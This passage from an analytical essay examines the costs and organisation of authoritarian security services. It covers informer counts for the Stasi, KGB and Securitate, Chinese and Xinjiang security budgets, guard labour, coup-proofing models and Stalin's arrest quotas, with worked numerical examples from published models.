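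The KGB had 165,000 informers across the Soviet Union in 1968, according to a ScienceBlog report on a book by Harrison, compared with about 1,500 undercover informants for the American FBI in 1976. The Soviet figure works out at 7 per 10,000 citizens, far below the Lithuanian density. *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* (Harrison and Zaksauskienė, 2014) mentions reasons for the KGB to watch Lithuania closely, such as its nuclear weapons sites, its large emigrant community in the West and its people's memory of independence. But if the Soviet total leaves out trusted persons, part of the gap comes from a difference in who was counted.

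Romania's secret police, the Securitate, is commonly said to have had 11,000 officers and half a million informers in the mid-1980s, when the country had about 22 million people.

| Secret police | Staff per 10,000 people | Informers per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1980s | 50 | 105 |
| Soviet Lithuania, 1961 | 4 | 20 |
| Soviet Union, 1968 | – | 7 |
| Romania, mid-1980s | 5 | about 230 |

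The Romanian figure would mean 45 informers for every officer, compared with two for every Stasi employee. No officer could meet 45 people regularly and in secret, so the half million probably includes many who reported rarely or had stopped. Lichter and colleagues warn that informer counts for other communist countries are uncertain, but conclude from other research that the density of informers in East Germany was at least as high as elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. A former Stasi colonel suggested that the East German count might reach 2 million, over eleven times the registered total, if it included occasional helpers.

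Staff numbers are safer to compare than informer numbers, and they suggest that the Stasi was an exception. Relative to population, the KGB had about a twelfth as many staff in Lithuania as the Stasi had in East Germany, even though armed resistance had continued in Lithuania after the Second World War. But the KGB could call on the army and police of the whole Soviet Union, so its payroll in Lithuania understates what controlling the country would have cost without that support.

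An informer's pay may be the smallest part of the expense of using him. Harrison writes that KGB officers had to find a suitable person, investigate him, recruit him, train him to win people's trust and then keep checking on him. Many of these relationships between officers and informers failed. People also knew that informers existed and sometimes turned away strangers on suspicion, which made each informer less useful and more expensive to train.

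The secret police's payroll also leaves out the costs they imposed on other organisations. Harrison and Zaksauskienė treat the KGB, which enforced secrecy and screened people for responsible jobs, as a regulator of the Soviet economy. Taxpayers fund a regulator, but the organisations it regulates bear the cost of complying. A Soviet factory that kept secret files and turned down a good engineer because of his past lost output as a result.

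### China's public security budget

China publishes a budget for public security that covers the police, prosecutors, courts, the justice administration and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Adrian Zenz's *China's Domestic Security Spending* (Jamestown Foundation, 2018) compares this budget with the defence budget, using national statistics that the finance ministry had stopped including in its own reports. The last row of the table adds an estimate for 2026.

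| Year | Public security (billion yuan) | Defence (billion yuan) | Public security as a share of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 349 | 355 | 98% |
| 2010 | 552 | 533 | 103% |
| 2014 | 836 | 829 | 101% |
| 2016 | 1,103 | 977 | 113% |
| 2017 | 1,240 | 1,046 (estimate) | 119% |
| 2026 (planned) | 1,650–1,840 (estimate) | 1,940 | 85–95% |

The defence figure for 2026 comes from a military spokesman quoted in CCTV+'s *China-Defense Spending Arrangement* (2026). The security figure is an estimate because China's budget reports break out public security spending only for the central government, as CSIS, an American think tank, points out. According to Report.az's *China sharply increases military spending*, the central government planned to spend 258 billion yuan on public security in 2026. In 2022 it paid 14 per cent of the national total. If that share has not changed, the national total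 for 2026 is about 1,840 billion yuan.

A separate calculation gives a lower figure of about 1,650 billion yuan for 2026. It assumes that public security still takes 5.5 per cent of all government spending, as it did in 2022. The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, puts total spending in 2025 at 28.7 trillion yuan and expects it to rise by 4.4 per cent in 2026 (*China's budget promises no major changes from last year*, 2026).

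On either estimate, China now spends less on public security than on defence, but part of this change is due to accounting. Published spending on the People's Armed Police fell by 40 per cent in 2019, from 205.6 to 123.6 billion yuan, though the force's work did not shrink by nearly that much. A reorganisation had moved its border units to the police ministry and its firefighters to a new emergency ministry, whose budget is not counted in the security total. That total also omits the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, whose budget is secret.

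China's official security spending doubled from 711 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022, but its share of government spending only slipped from 5.6 to 5.5 per cent. If that share was the same in 2025, public security cost about 1.1 per cent of national output. Social security took about 15 per cent of the budget in 2025, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. On these figures, the state doesn't seem to be struggling to pay its police. However, the figures include ordinary policing and leave out the security work of schools, state companies and neighbourhood committees, so the cost of political control could be much lower or somewhat higher.

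### Xinjiang

Comparing regions within China gives a closer estimate of the extra cost of repression, because the accounting rules are the same. Xinjiang, in the north-west, is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Its regional government spent 5.45 billion yuan on domestic security in 2007 and 30.05 billion in 2016, then almost doubled that to 57.95 billion in 2017. Zenz attributes the jump to Chen Quanguo, the region's Communist Party secretary, who hired police and built police stations on an unprecedented scale. In *Xinjiang's Re-Education and Securitization Campaign*, another Jamestown Foundation article, he links the extra money for the justice system to the region's re-education camps.

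Zenz also considers a more innocent explanation, that western China had too few police and was catching up. But Xinjiang already spent slightly more per person than the national average before 2009, so catching up cannot explain the later increase. By 2017 it spent 2,417 yuan per person, compared with an average of 763 for all provinces and regions. Policing a large, thinly populated region is always expensive, but that does not explain the increase either, because Xinjiang did not become more thinly populated in 2017.

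Xinjiang spent 1,654 yuan more per person than the average, or some 40 billion yuan a year for its roughly 24 million people. This was only about 3 per cent of China's national spending on domestic security, but it was a heavy burden for the region. Xinjiang's security budget came to about 5 per cent of its output of around 1.1 trillion yuan, compared with about 1.3 per cent for the average province. These figures understate the cost, because the central government paid for many of the armed police in restive regions and that spending does not appear in regional budgets, as Zenz shows in *Corralling the People's Armed Police*, also for the Jamestown Foundation.

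If China had policed everyone at Xinjiang's rate in 2017, its provinces would have spent about 3.4 trillion yuan, or 4 per cent of national output. Many states have spent a larger share on their armies. The real cost would have been higher, because hiring millions more police would have pushed up their wages, and the calculation leaves out the damage to the economy. It also assumes that the police would stay loyal and that no other region would be left to send reinforcements.

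### Chinese informers and local budgets

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends more on people and organisation than on cameras. Speaking to the China Leadership Monitor, he estimated that *xinxiyuan*, the most common kind of informer, make up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. This is close to the Stasi's density of informers, and it excludes the more specialised informers whom the police recruit. Pei calls it a rough estimate, pieced together from local government yearbooks.

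Most of these people are unpaid. If each spent one hour a week on the task, they would do the work of about 245,000 to 385,000 full-time employees. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, an interview with Rachel Cheung (2024), Pei says that only about 3 per cent of what *xinxiyuan* report concerns people the party considers enemies, such as dissidents. The rest is about society in general and warns officials of trouble that may be developing.

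Unpaid help keeps the secret police small. Pei calculates that China would need about 8.5 million secret police officers to match the Stasi's ratio to the population, but its entire uniformed police force is only about 2 million. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because nearly half the Stasi's staff were guards, clerks and others in supporting jobs. Even 4 million secret police officers, though, would be twice as many as all of China's uniformed police.

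Close surveillance still takes many people. At sensitive times, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to a single target. Pei estimates that the two main watch lists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people. Guarding all of them this closely would take 36 to 64 million watchers, so the police can do it for only a few. He thinks the system works well as long as only about 1 per cent of the population needs watching, but that another 1 per cent could overwhelm it.

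Local governments' share of public security spending rose from 83 per cent in 2012 to 86 per cent in 2022, and many of them are now short of money. BOFIT reports that national budget revenue fell by 2 per cent in 2025. Pei expects the shortage to affect surveillance technology first, because cameras need constant cleaning and new software. He rejects the idea that high-tech surveillance saves money. The party also has to pay the attendants who patrol each neighbourhood "grid" of about 1,000 people, and he expects informers to demand more money in hard times.

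Some local police forces in China appear to have covered budget shortfalls by inflating fines and seizing property, sometimes from businesses outside their area. This shifts part of the cost of security from the government budget to the businesses the police choose to raid. China's chief prosecutors began a campaign against the practice in spring 2025.

### Police and guards in freer countries

In *Guard Labor* (2004), the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev try to measure how much work goes into enforcing rules in any society, free or not. They begin with an employer who can't fully observe how hard his employees work. He hires supervisors, pays more than the workers could get elsewhere and threatens to dismiss anyone who slacks. The threat works only if dismissed workers would have trouble finding another job, so unemployment helps keep employees working hard. In their model, the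 government also taxes profits to protect property. The best tax rate for owners is the one at which a small increase would take as much from them as it saved them in losses.

This reasoning leads to a broad measure of guard labour that includes supervisors, soldiers, police, prison staff, prisoners and the unemployed (Newsweek 2013). By this measure, roughly one in four American workers did guard labour, four times the share in 1890, according to the two economists, quoted in Econlib (2007). They also put Sweden's share at less than half the American share.

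Much of this total has nothing to do with repression. It includes unemployed people, who guard nobody even if their example affects those with jobs, and supervisors, most of whom spend some of their time organising work. Narrower counts have problems too. The official category of "protective services" includes firefighters and animal-control officers, and private security guards make up only about a third of it, according to Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people who earn their living guarding other people's stuff?* Protective services, the armed forces and arms workers together came to 5.2 million Americans in 2011. That was about 3.4 per cent of the labour force, a seventh of the share on the broadest measure.

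A large number of guards does not reliably indicate dictatorship. In a comparison of 16 countries in 2000, reproduced by The Society Pages, the United States had the most protective service workers per 10,000 workers and the most unequal incomes. Jayadev's *Estimating Guard Labor* finds that guard labour is more common in countries with more inequality and political conflict, and less common where governments have more legitimacy. These correlations do not establish causation.

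Bowles and Jayadev also acknowledge that many countries do not leave enforcement solely to the specialists they counted. This matters greatly for China, where neighbours and party members do work that would elsewhere require paid guards. The statistics understate how much labour enforcement takes in a dictatorship that can call on millions of unpaid helpers.

Zenz's comparison of China with the United States covers roughly the same services in both, including police, courts and prisons. He estimates that, after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, China spent the equivalent of $349 billion on security in 2017, more than twice the $165 billion the United States spent. But China had over four times as many people, so it spent about $250 per person and the United States about $510. As a share of national output, China spent roughly 1.5 per cent and the United States 0.8 per cent.

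The gap of 0.7 per cent of output is a very loose estimate of what China's political system added to the cost of keeping order. Zenz calls his American figure a rough approximation, and the gap would be narrower if the true figure were higher. Counting China's secret and unpaid services would widen it. The direct cost of repression could be several times this estimate and still be less than many countries spend on defence.

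### Whether the security bill has bankrupted a regime

No known regime has clearly gone bankrupt because of its spending on internal security alone. East Germany had the largest secret police for its size of the countries compared here, and it came close to bankruptcy in the 1980s. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, attributes that danger to rising debt, at a time when the state was also paying for rent subsidies, childcare and higher pensions. Malycha (2014) describes how the Stasi's own analysts told Mielke about flaws in the planned economy. Closing the ministry might have freed 2 per cent of output a year, which would have helped but would not have corrected those flaws. The Stasi's failure in 1989 was not due to a lack of staff either.

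Duvalier spent nearly all of Haiti's tax revenue on control and still died in office. In Bellin's African cases, the security forces did run out of money, but general fiscal crises were the cause. These cases are too few to prove that security spending could never ruin a state, and the indirect costs of repression might do far more damage than the security payroll.

A ruler who runs short of money can also change his methods before giving up control. Pei expects a long economic slump to weaken Chinese surveillance, but he doesn't think this alone would bring down the Communist Party. If the party can no longer afford to find its opponents early, he expects it to respond more harshly once unrest breaks out.

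## Keeping the security services obedient

A ruler can pay his security services in full and still not be protected. They have weapons, and they often know more than he does about the threats he faces. They can overthrow him, take bribes instead of looking for his opponents, or ignore his orders during a revolt. This is an agency problem: the ruler needs subordinates to do what he wants, but their aims differ from his and he can't fully observe them. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that the military took part in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008.

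Much of the cost of keeping the security services obedient does not appear in any budget. A ruler who keeps his army small because he fears a coup seems to be saving money, but he is less able to put down a revolt. If he lets his generals run businesses or veto policies in return for their loyalty, he gives up revenue and power without recording any expense.

### Officers who want influence and officers who want bribes

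Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model a ruler and a security agency whose job is to stop opponents before they can organise. The agency can enrich itself in two ways. "Politics" means using its influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gains from power. "Corruption" means making money without reducing the ruler's gains, perhaps by taking bribes from smugglers.

Dragu and Przeworski conclude that a ruler would prefer ambitious officers to corrupt ones. He is more likely to stay in power when politics is the security agency's only temptation than when it can also choose corruption. Both he and the agency are also better off without the option of corruption.

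An example with invented numbers, much simpler than their model, shows one way this can happen. Suppose power is worth 100 to the ruler if he survives and nothing if he falls. His chance of survival is 90 per cent if the security chief does his job and 50 per cent if the chief is busy with other things. The ruler can promise the chief a reward if the regime survives.

If the chief's only alternative is political intrigue, it might win him 20 of the ruler's 100, provided the regime survives. A reward of 25 is then just enough to keep him at work, because working and plotting are each worth 22.5 to him on average. The ruler has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the other 75, which is worth 67.5 to him on average.

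Suppose the chief could instead collect 20 in bribes and keep the money even if the regime fell. The ruler would have to offer him 50 to keep him at work, which would leave the ruler 45 on average. The ruler does better to offer nothing and put up with the bribes, which leaves him 50 on average. The chief ends up with 20 instead of 22.5, and the regime's chance of survival drops from 90 to 50 per cent. The chief would gain if he could convincingly promise to refuse bribes, but the ruler has no reason to believe him.

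Threats can help. If the risk of prison made the bribes worth 12 to the chief instead of 20, a reward of 30 would keep him at work and leave the ruler with 63. But the ruler would need inspectors who did not take bribes themselves.

In this example, a more capable chief can leave the ruler worse off. Suppose a clever chief could raise the ruler's chance of survival to 95 per cent but could also collect 20 in bribes, while a duller one could collect only 8. The clever chief would need a reward of about 44, leaving the ruler with about 53. The duller one would still work for 25, leaving the ruler with 67.5.

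### Why a larger budget can buy less protection

*Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) models corruption within the security service. The ruler has wealth W and gives the service a budget B. The service spends S on protecting him and pockets the rest, and he can neither see nor punish the theft. The regime survives with probability αS, where α measures the service's competence. If the regime falls, the service loses a share γ of what it has pocketed. This share is low if the service keeps its money abroad, and 1 if its wealth depends entirely on the ruler.

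The service chooses S to make this as large as possible:

(B − S) × (1 − γ + γαS)

The first bracket is the money it pockets, and the second is the share it expects to keep. If it spends too little on protection, it risks losing its money when the regime falls, but if it spends the whole budget it has no money to lose. Its best choice is

S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ)

or zero if that number is negative. Even a completely dependent service therefore pockets half the budget.

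The ruler in the paper doesn't know how competent the service is, but the main result is the same if he does. His best budget is then W/2 + (1 − γ)/(2αγ). With wealth of 100 and a service so competent that each unit spent on protection adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, the formulas give these results:

| Share of its gains the service would lose | Budget | Spent on protection | Pocketed | Chance of survival |
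|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25% |
| 80% | 62.5 | 18.75 | 43.75 | 19% |
| 67% | 75 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 12.5% |

The low chances of survival result from the simple assumptions and aren't estimates for real regimes. When the service depends less on the ruler, he raises its budget to give it more reason to protect him. But the amount it keeps for itself rises by more than the budget does, so he is less safe despite paying more.

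When the security budget grows because the ruler has become richer, however, his chance of survival rises. If the service would lose 80 per cent of its gains and his wealth rises from 80 to 100, the budget rises from 52.5 to 62.5 and his chance of survival from 14 to 19 per cent. Dragu and Gieczewski therefore suggest that researchers lower their estimate of a regime's strength when its security budget is unusually large for its wealth, unless it obviously needs a large budget, as Israel does.

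In this model, competence always helps the ruler if nothing else changes, because a competent service also has more reason to spend money on protection. But a competent service may depend on him less. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) argues that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little motive to save the ruler. Paine expects them to be loyal only when the opposition is radical enough to threaten the whole elite.

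In Dragu and Gieczewski's formulas, the fully competent service in the last row of the table costs 75 and gives the ruler a 12.5 per cent chance of survival. A service that is a fifth less competent but wholly dependent costs 50 and gives him a 20 per cent chance.

### The Stasi in October 1989

Dragu and Gieczewski use the example of the Stasi, which grew through the 1980s. They argue that corruption and other agency problems still left it unable to suppress the protests of 1989. On 8 October, Honecker and Mielke ordered "Plan X", which involved declaring a state of emergency and detaining large numbers of East Germans indefinitely. According to Koehler's history of the Stasi, which they cite, local Stasi offices ignored Mielke's order to begin the arrests. The next evening about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass.

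This is good evidence that a huge staff did not guarantee obedience, but it does little to support the model. Dragu and Gieczewski don't measure corruption in the Stasi or show that it was increasing. In their model, a service protects its ruler less when its officers have less to lose from his fall. Stasi officers presumably had a great deal to lose, since few had money abroad or could expect a career under another government. The Stasi's growth had also slowed in the 1980s, which doesn't suggest that its ruler was paying more and more to motivate an unreliable service.

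The local officers may have thought arrests would not work. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes some protests as "ungovernable", meaning officials can't control them with the tactics they have. Some officials know better than their superiors which protests are ungovernable, which gives them an opportunity to defy orders.

Even obedient officers might have failed. Svolik (2012) argues in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that police and internal security agencies lack the staff, equipment and training to suppress tens of thousands of protesters, so a dictator's last resort is the army. The strongest army in East Germany was the Soviet one, and Moscow did not use it to save Honecker. Disobedience and lack of means may both have mattered, but one ignored order doesn't show how much each contributed.

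### One service or several

In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens argues that a ruler has to choose which danger to guard against when he organises his security services, a problem she calls the "coercive dilemma". A ruler who mainly fears a coup divides his forces into rival agencies and recruits from a narrow, trusted group. One who mainly fears the public builds a single, coordinated service that recruits from across society.

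Rival agencies collect and analyse information badly, and officers from a narrow group have fewer contacts among the people they watch. Such services find it harder to identify individual opponents before a protest begins. Greitens argues that they also have professional and social incentives to use more violence. A unified and inclusive service knows more about the public and can rely on surveillance and selective arrests, but it gives the ruler less protection against a coup.

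Her evidence comes mainly from Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, with shorter studies of other countries. The table draws on both her book and her doctoral dissertation, Greitens (2013), *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*.

| Country | Organisation of the security services | State violence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Unified after 1955 | Thousands killed in the early years, almost no executions in the last two decades |
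| Philippines under Marcos | Several agencies without a coordinator | Rose steadily |
| South Korea | Divided under Park, unified under Chun | Rose and fell, and varied by region |
| Chile | Divided from 1973 to 1977, then unified until 1990 | High at first, then fell |

The United States pressed all three Asian governments to reduce abuses, so that pressure alone can't explain why their records differed. But violence in Taiwan and Chile may have fallen partly because the regimes had already killed, jailed or frightened their most active opponents. That explanation doesn't fit the Philippines, where violence kept rising.

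Judging by Greitens's staffing figures, using less violence can require many more people. Taiwan had one internal security employee for every 132 people, compared with one for every 1,120 in the Philippines and one for every 5,090 in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In a country of 20 million, these ratios would give about 152,000, 18,000 and 4,000 employees. A ruler who chooses the unified design may therefore pay far more in salaries, even if the security services kill fewer people.

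In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26*, Feaver, Brooks and colleagues (2019) praise the book but question how stark the choice is. Risa Brooks points out that Hosni Mubarak prevented a coup in Egypt for three decades through a bargain with the army, without dividing his security forces. Some communist governments in Eastern Europe also prevented coups with centralised security services.

Greitens could answer that these rulers had little reason to fear a coup. Brooks replies that they may have felt safe because their methods of controlling the services worked. If so, the low threat can't explain why they chose a unified service. Joseph Wright, another reviewer, notes that almost all the dictatorships Greitens studied became democracies peacefully. Most dictatorships since 1945 have survived, given way to another dictatorship or ended violently, so her findings may not apply to them.

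### The price of relying on soldiers

A ruler who expects a mass uprising needs a strong army, but a strong army can also remove him. Researchers call this the guardianship dilemma. Svolik describes this dilemma in Tunisia, where presidents Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. When some soldiers tried to take part in the ruling party's congress in 1979, Bourguiba refused to attend and dismissed the defence minister. Neither president fell to an army coup, but this policy left Ben Ali vulnerable to a mass uprising. When protests overwhelmed his police, the army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, refused an order to help them, and Ben Ali fled in January 2011.

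When the public poses an exceptionally large threat, the army can demand almost anything. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural education. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress complied because it expected a coup if it refused.

Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, predicts that military intervention is most likely at intermediate levels of mass threat, because the government and the army then each test how far the other will go. He finds support for this in data from many countries. Governments can also offer armies more than pay in return for their support. Svolik compares the businesses run by the Egyptian and Syrian armies to the money that Roman emperors gave their guards.

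McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the usual account overlooks how a serious threat can make a general more loyal. A general who seizes power must then face whatever threatened the old ruler. After soldiers overthrew Mali's government in 2012, for example, they still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion.

In their model, the army has strength A, which combines the general's skill with the resources the ruler gives him. The ruler's own guards have strength 1 and the threat has strength T. The general values ruling the country at 1, his present position at b and the cost of attempting a coup at c. He stays loyal if

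T ≥ (A/c) × [A/(A + 1) − (b + c)]

Suppose b is 0.25, c is 0.3 and the army is four times as strong as the guards. A coup would then succeed four times out of five. If the threat has strength 2, the army would defeat it two times out of three. Loyalty is worth 0.17 to the general and a coup is worth 0.23, so he attempts one. If the threat has strength 8, the army would defeat it one time in three. Loyalty is then worth 0.08 and a coup is worth less than nothing, so he stays loyal.

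A ruler who knows that the threat has strength 2 can prevent the coup by reducing the army's strength from 4 to 3. This lowers his military budget, but it also lowers the army's chance of defeating the threat from 67 to 60 per cent.

In this model, coups happen only when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler can't tell whether the threat has strength 2 or 8. An army of strength 3 would be loyal in both cases, but would have only a 27 per cent chance of defeating the larger threat. An army of strength 7 would have a 47 per cent chance of defeating it, but would attempt a coup if the threat were the smaller one.

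McMahon and Slantchev reject Svolik's explanation that coups occur because soldiers can't tell whether the ruler has kept his side of the bargain. They point out that the army can easily see military budgets and regulations, and helps write them. To support their own account, they cite research finding that coups are less common during wars and international crises, when the danger is obvious to everyone. But officers who are busy fighting also have fewer opportunities to plot.

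In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general can only obey or attempt a coup, but real generals can also stand aside, as Ammar did. Paine's model includes this option, which weakens the reassuring part of McMahon and Slantchev's argument, because a revolt that looks dangerous enough to deter a general from seizing power may also deter him from defending the government.

### Who watches the watchers

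A ruler who appoints inspectors to check his officers also needs people to check the inspectors. If one inspector can check ten people, 50,000 officers need 5,000 inspectors, who need 500 inspectors of their own, then 50 and then 5. These 5,555 inspectors add only about 11 per cent to the staff. The harder problem is that only the ruler can check the five at the top. Extra layers also give reports more chances to become distorted on their way up.

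Rulers can avoid an endless chain of overseers by making rival forces check each other. Saddam Hussein had several intelligence agencies, a Popular Army, a Republican Guard, a Special Republican Guard and a force called Saddam's Fedayeen, with no single authority coordinating them. De Bruin writes in *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who balance the army with presidential guards, militarised police and other forces outside its command. If Greitens is right, this also leads to poorer intelligence and more violence.

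Brooks writes that the communist governments of Eastern Europe solved the problem differently, by having party officials closely monitor a professional army. Party officials can be disloyal too, but they and the officers answer to different superiors, so a plot that needs help from both is harder to hide.

Rotation stops commanders from building a personal following or a steady income from bribes, but each new commander has to learn the district and its informers from scratch. Stalin used a far more brutal form of rotation. He had two former heads of his secret police shot, Genrikh Yagoda in 1938 and Yagoda's successor, Nikolai Yezhov, in 1940. This method is also dangerous for the ruler, because a chief who expects to be killed has a strong reason to move against the ruler first.

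A ruler can also choose officers who would suffer if he fell. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad and his son Bashar favored Alawis, members of their own religious minority, for important security posts. Svolik suggests that many of these officers fought for the regime because they feared its fall would bring down all Alawis. In the earlier example from McMahon and Slantchev's model, raising the value of the general's present position from 0.25 to 0.4 would keep him loyal without cutting the army.

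But favouring one group leaves others with a grievance. McMahon and Slantchev describe research by Philip Roessler on sub-Saharan Africa, where rulers who shut rival ethnic elites out of the security forces reduced the risk of a coup but made civil war more likely.

Shared guilt can work in a similar way. An officer who has tortured prisoners may fear a trial under the next government, which gives him a reason to defend the present one. He loses that reason if he expects an amnesty, or if he thinks the regime will fall anyway and further killing would only worsen his punishment.

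Commanders who fought alongside their ruler may need fewer rewards to stay loyal. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine find that regimes founded by rebels are usually very durable. To win a long war, a rebel leader has to give his commanders real authority, and Meng and Paine argue that this shared history makes his later promises to share power believable. A ruler who inherits an army, as Mubarak and Bashar al-Assad did, has no such history with its commanders and may have to buy their loyalty with privileges.

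## Finding hidden opponents without punishing everyone else

Even an obedient secret police has to work out whom to arrest. A dictator's opponents have good reason to behave like his supporters, and they hide their dissent more carefully when he punishes it more harshly.

### What fear does to information

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly professing views one does not hold. Suppose 5 in 100 people dislike the ruler of one country and 60 in 100 dislike the ruler of another. If fear leaves only 2 in 100 willing to criticise the ruler in either country, both rulers appear to have 98 per cent support, and neither can tell from that figure how many people dislike him.

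This is the problem behind Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma. In August 1968, tens of thousands of Romanians in Bucharest's Palace Square cheered their leader, Nicolae Ceauşescu, when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In late 1989, four days before his death, he spoke there again to a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled, and people jeered. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?* that the video shows his shock.

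Some rulers try to get around the problem by finding out what the public thinks without revealing it to the public. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) mentions petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read.

Fear also hides opponents from each other, which helps the ruler. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argues that the extent of discontent in East Germany became widely understood only after people protested. Preference falsification therefore makes a ruler's opponents less confident, although it also deprives him of information.

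### Mobilising for nothing, or failing to mobilise

Gehlbach and colleagues built a model to find out which effect is stronger. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see the same public sign of his popularity. A popular ruler always appears popular. An unpopular one appears popular with probability q, which rises with repression because more people falsify their preferences. If both sides initially thought he was popular with probability p, then after seeing signs of support they put the probability at

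p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. If he does, he survives but has to pay for the mobilisation, which costs a more repressive regime less because its forces are already on the payroll. If he doesn't, the opposition can challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular. He can therefore err by mobilising when there is no threat or by failing to mobilise when there is one.

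Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 40 per cent, power is worth 100 to whoever holds it, and mounting a challenge reduces the opposition's payoff by 30. The opposition will challenge a ruler who hasn't mobilised if it thinks he is more than 30 per cent likely to be unpopular.

| Regime | Chance that an unpopular ruler appears popular | Cost of mobilising | Chance that apparent support is real | What happens when he appears popular | Overall risk of overthrow | Average value to the ruler |
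|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 80 | 77% | Neither side acts | 0% | 62 |
| Moderate | 50% | 50 | 57% | He does nothing and the opposition challenges him | 30% | 55 |
| Severe | 90% | 20 | 43% | He mobilises and the opposition stays at home | 0% | 80 |

When the ruler appears unpopular, everyone knows he is, so he mobilises in all three regimes. The moderate regime is the dangerous one because its ruler prefers a 57 per cent chance of keeping 100 to a guaranteed 50, and therefore gambles that his apparent support is real. Gehlbach and colleagues think Ceauşescu lost such a gamble.

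The severe ruler knows least about his popularity, yet he is perfectly safe, because force is so easy for him to use that he uses it every time. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't make extreme repression self-defeating in this model. But this result assumes that mobilising always works, and it didn't for East Germany's leaders in October 1989. The model also uses one measure of repressiveness to set both how much people hide and how easily the ruler can mobilise. A regime could frighten people into silence and still have slow, expensive security forces, which would leave its ruler both ignorant of his popularity and unprotected.

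The model also leaves out the cost of building the security apparatus. In the example, the severe regime is worth 18 more to the ruler than the mild one, so he would prefer the mild one if the severe one cost over 18 more to maintain.

A ruler can also reduce the danger by holding an election that he might lose. Suppose the moderate ruler arranges to win whenever he is popular, and to win by fraud 57 per cent of the time when he isn't. After a victory, the opposition thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he is popular, which is just enough to deter it from protesting. If he appeared popular before the vote, his chance of surviving without mobilising rises from 57 to 82 per cent. But if building a repressive apparatus is neither very easy nor very hard, a ruler who can hold such elections chooses more repression than one who can't.

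In an earlier version of the work, *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2022), Gehlbach and Luo went further, finding that the dilemma disappears if a ruler can adjust punishments to produce any level of self-censorship he likes. It is hard to believe that any real ruler could control self-censorship so precisely.

### Stalin's quotas

A ruler who can't identify his opponents may decide to kill or imprison everyone who might be one. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006) uses Soviet archives to argue that Stalin did this deliberately. It covers three campaigns against ordinary citizens, not his purge of the party elite. The first targeted "kulaks", the richer peasants. The "mass operations" of 1937 and 1938 targeted a much vaguer list of enemies, and the "national operations" targeted ethnic minorities such as Poles and Germans.

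| Campaign | Original quota | Executed | Imprisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulaks, to May 1930 | 60,000 | 18,000 | 47,000 |
| Mass operations, August 1937 to November 1938 | 268,950 | 386,798 | 380,599 |
| National operations, 1937–38 | None | 247,175 | 96,556 |

The figures for kulaks leave out deportations. The government planned to deport 154,000 families by May 1930 but deported only 99,515, mainly because transporting and resettling them was expensive. The police still exceeded their quota for imprisonment and execution.

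Stalin told citizens to report anything suspicious even if they were right only 5 per cent of the time. He also said that killing party members achieved its goal even if only 5 per cent of them were real enemies. Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the secret police during the mass operations, told his officers it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away".

In the model that Gregory and colleagues propose, a revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a certain share of the population. The ruler knows how many enemies he has but not who they are. The police label each person as an enemy or as harmless, and are right with probability r. If a is the share of enemies in the population, the share of real enemies among the people they label as enemies is

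h = r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a))

If t is the largest share of enemies the ruler can safely tolerate, he has to remove this share of the population:

m = (a − t) / (h − t)

Suppose a tenth of a population of one million are enemies of the ruler, and he is safe if he reduces their share to 8 per cent.

| Accuracy of the police | People removed | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21,700 | 0 |
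| 90% | 47,600 | 23,800 |
| 70% | 158,900 | 126,200 |

Worse information makes this ruler kill or imprison more people. At 70 per cent accuracy, he removes seven times as many as he would with perfect information. Removing more people is also a greater burden on him, which he weighs in the model against holding free elections. The Bolsheviks had won only a quarter of the votes in the Constituent Assembly election after the revolution, so Stalin had little reason to find free elections attractive.

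The archives fit the model in some respects. In 1930 officials could recognise a kulak by his land and livestock, and the police checked the tax records of peasants who said they were too poor to qualify. About a third of the people arrested were imprisoned or executed. In 1937, when the targets included "socially dangerous elements", 85 per cent of those arrested were imprisoned or executed. Relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month protesting that prisoners were innocent, with almost no effect. By the end of the 1930s the secret police had about 500,000 informants, but Gregory and colleagues think its information about who was an enemy had become worse.

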